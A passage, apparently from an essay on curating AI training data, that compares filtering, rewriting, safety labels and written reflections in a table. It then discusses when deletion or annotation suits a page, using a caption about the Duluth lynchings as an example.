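| Filtering | Nothing | Useful knowledge goes too | The model may not learn to recognize harm |
| Rewriting | The subject and some of the facts | A model has to write billions of words | Omissions and inventions that are hard to trace |
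| Harm tags with SafeBeam | Every word | Slower answers | Users can switch off SafeBeam |
| Safety labels | Every word | A classifier has to read the whole corpus | Finetuning can erase the habit |
| Written reflections | Every word | A model has to write each comment | The comments may be wrong or one-sided |
| Documents about AI | Every word | A few points on benchmarks | Little effect outside the conduct they describe |

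A developer can combine these methods, and Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples, rewriting some harmful discussions and filtering out the worst. The choice could depend on the page. Deletion suits a recipe for a weapon. Private addresses should be removed from a page, because adding a note would not protect the people who live there. Rewriting has an advantage for a page that is mostly abuse, because a model trained on the original is still trained to produce slurs even if a note condemns them.

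The Duluth caption needs none of this. A developer could keep its few sentences and add a note explaining that the accusation against the victims was false and that the souvenirs show how many people approved. If the model writing the note invented a detail, such as some trees, the caption would still contain the city and the year, so anyone checking the corpus could look up what happened.
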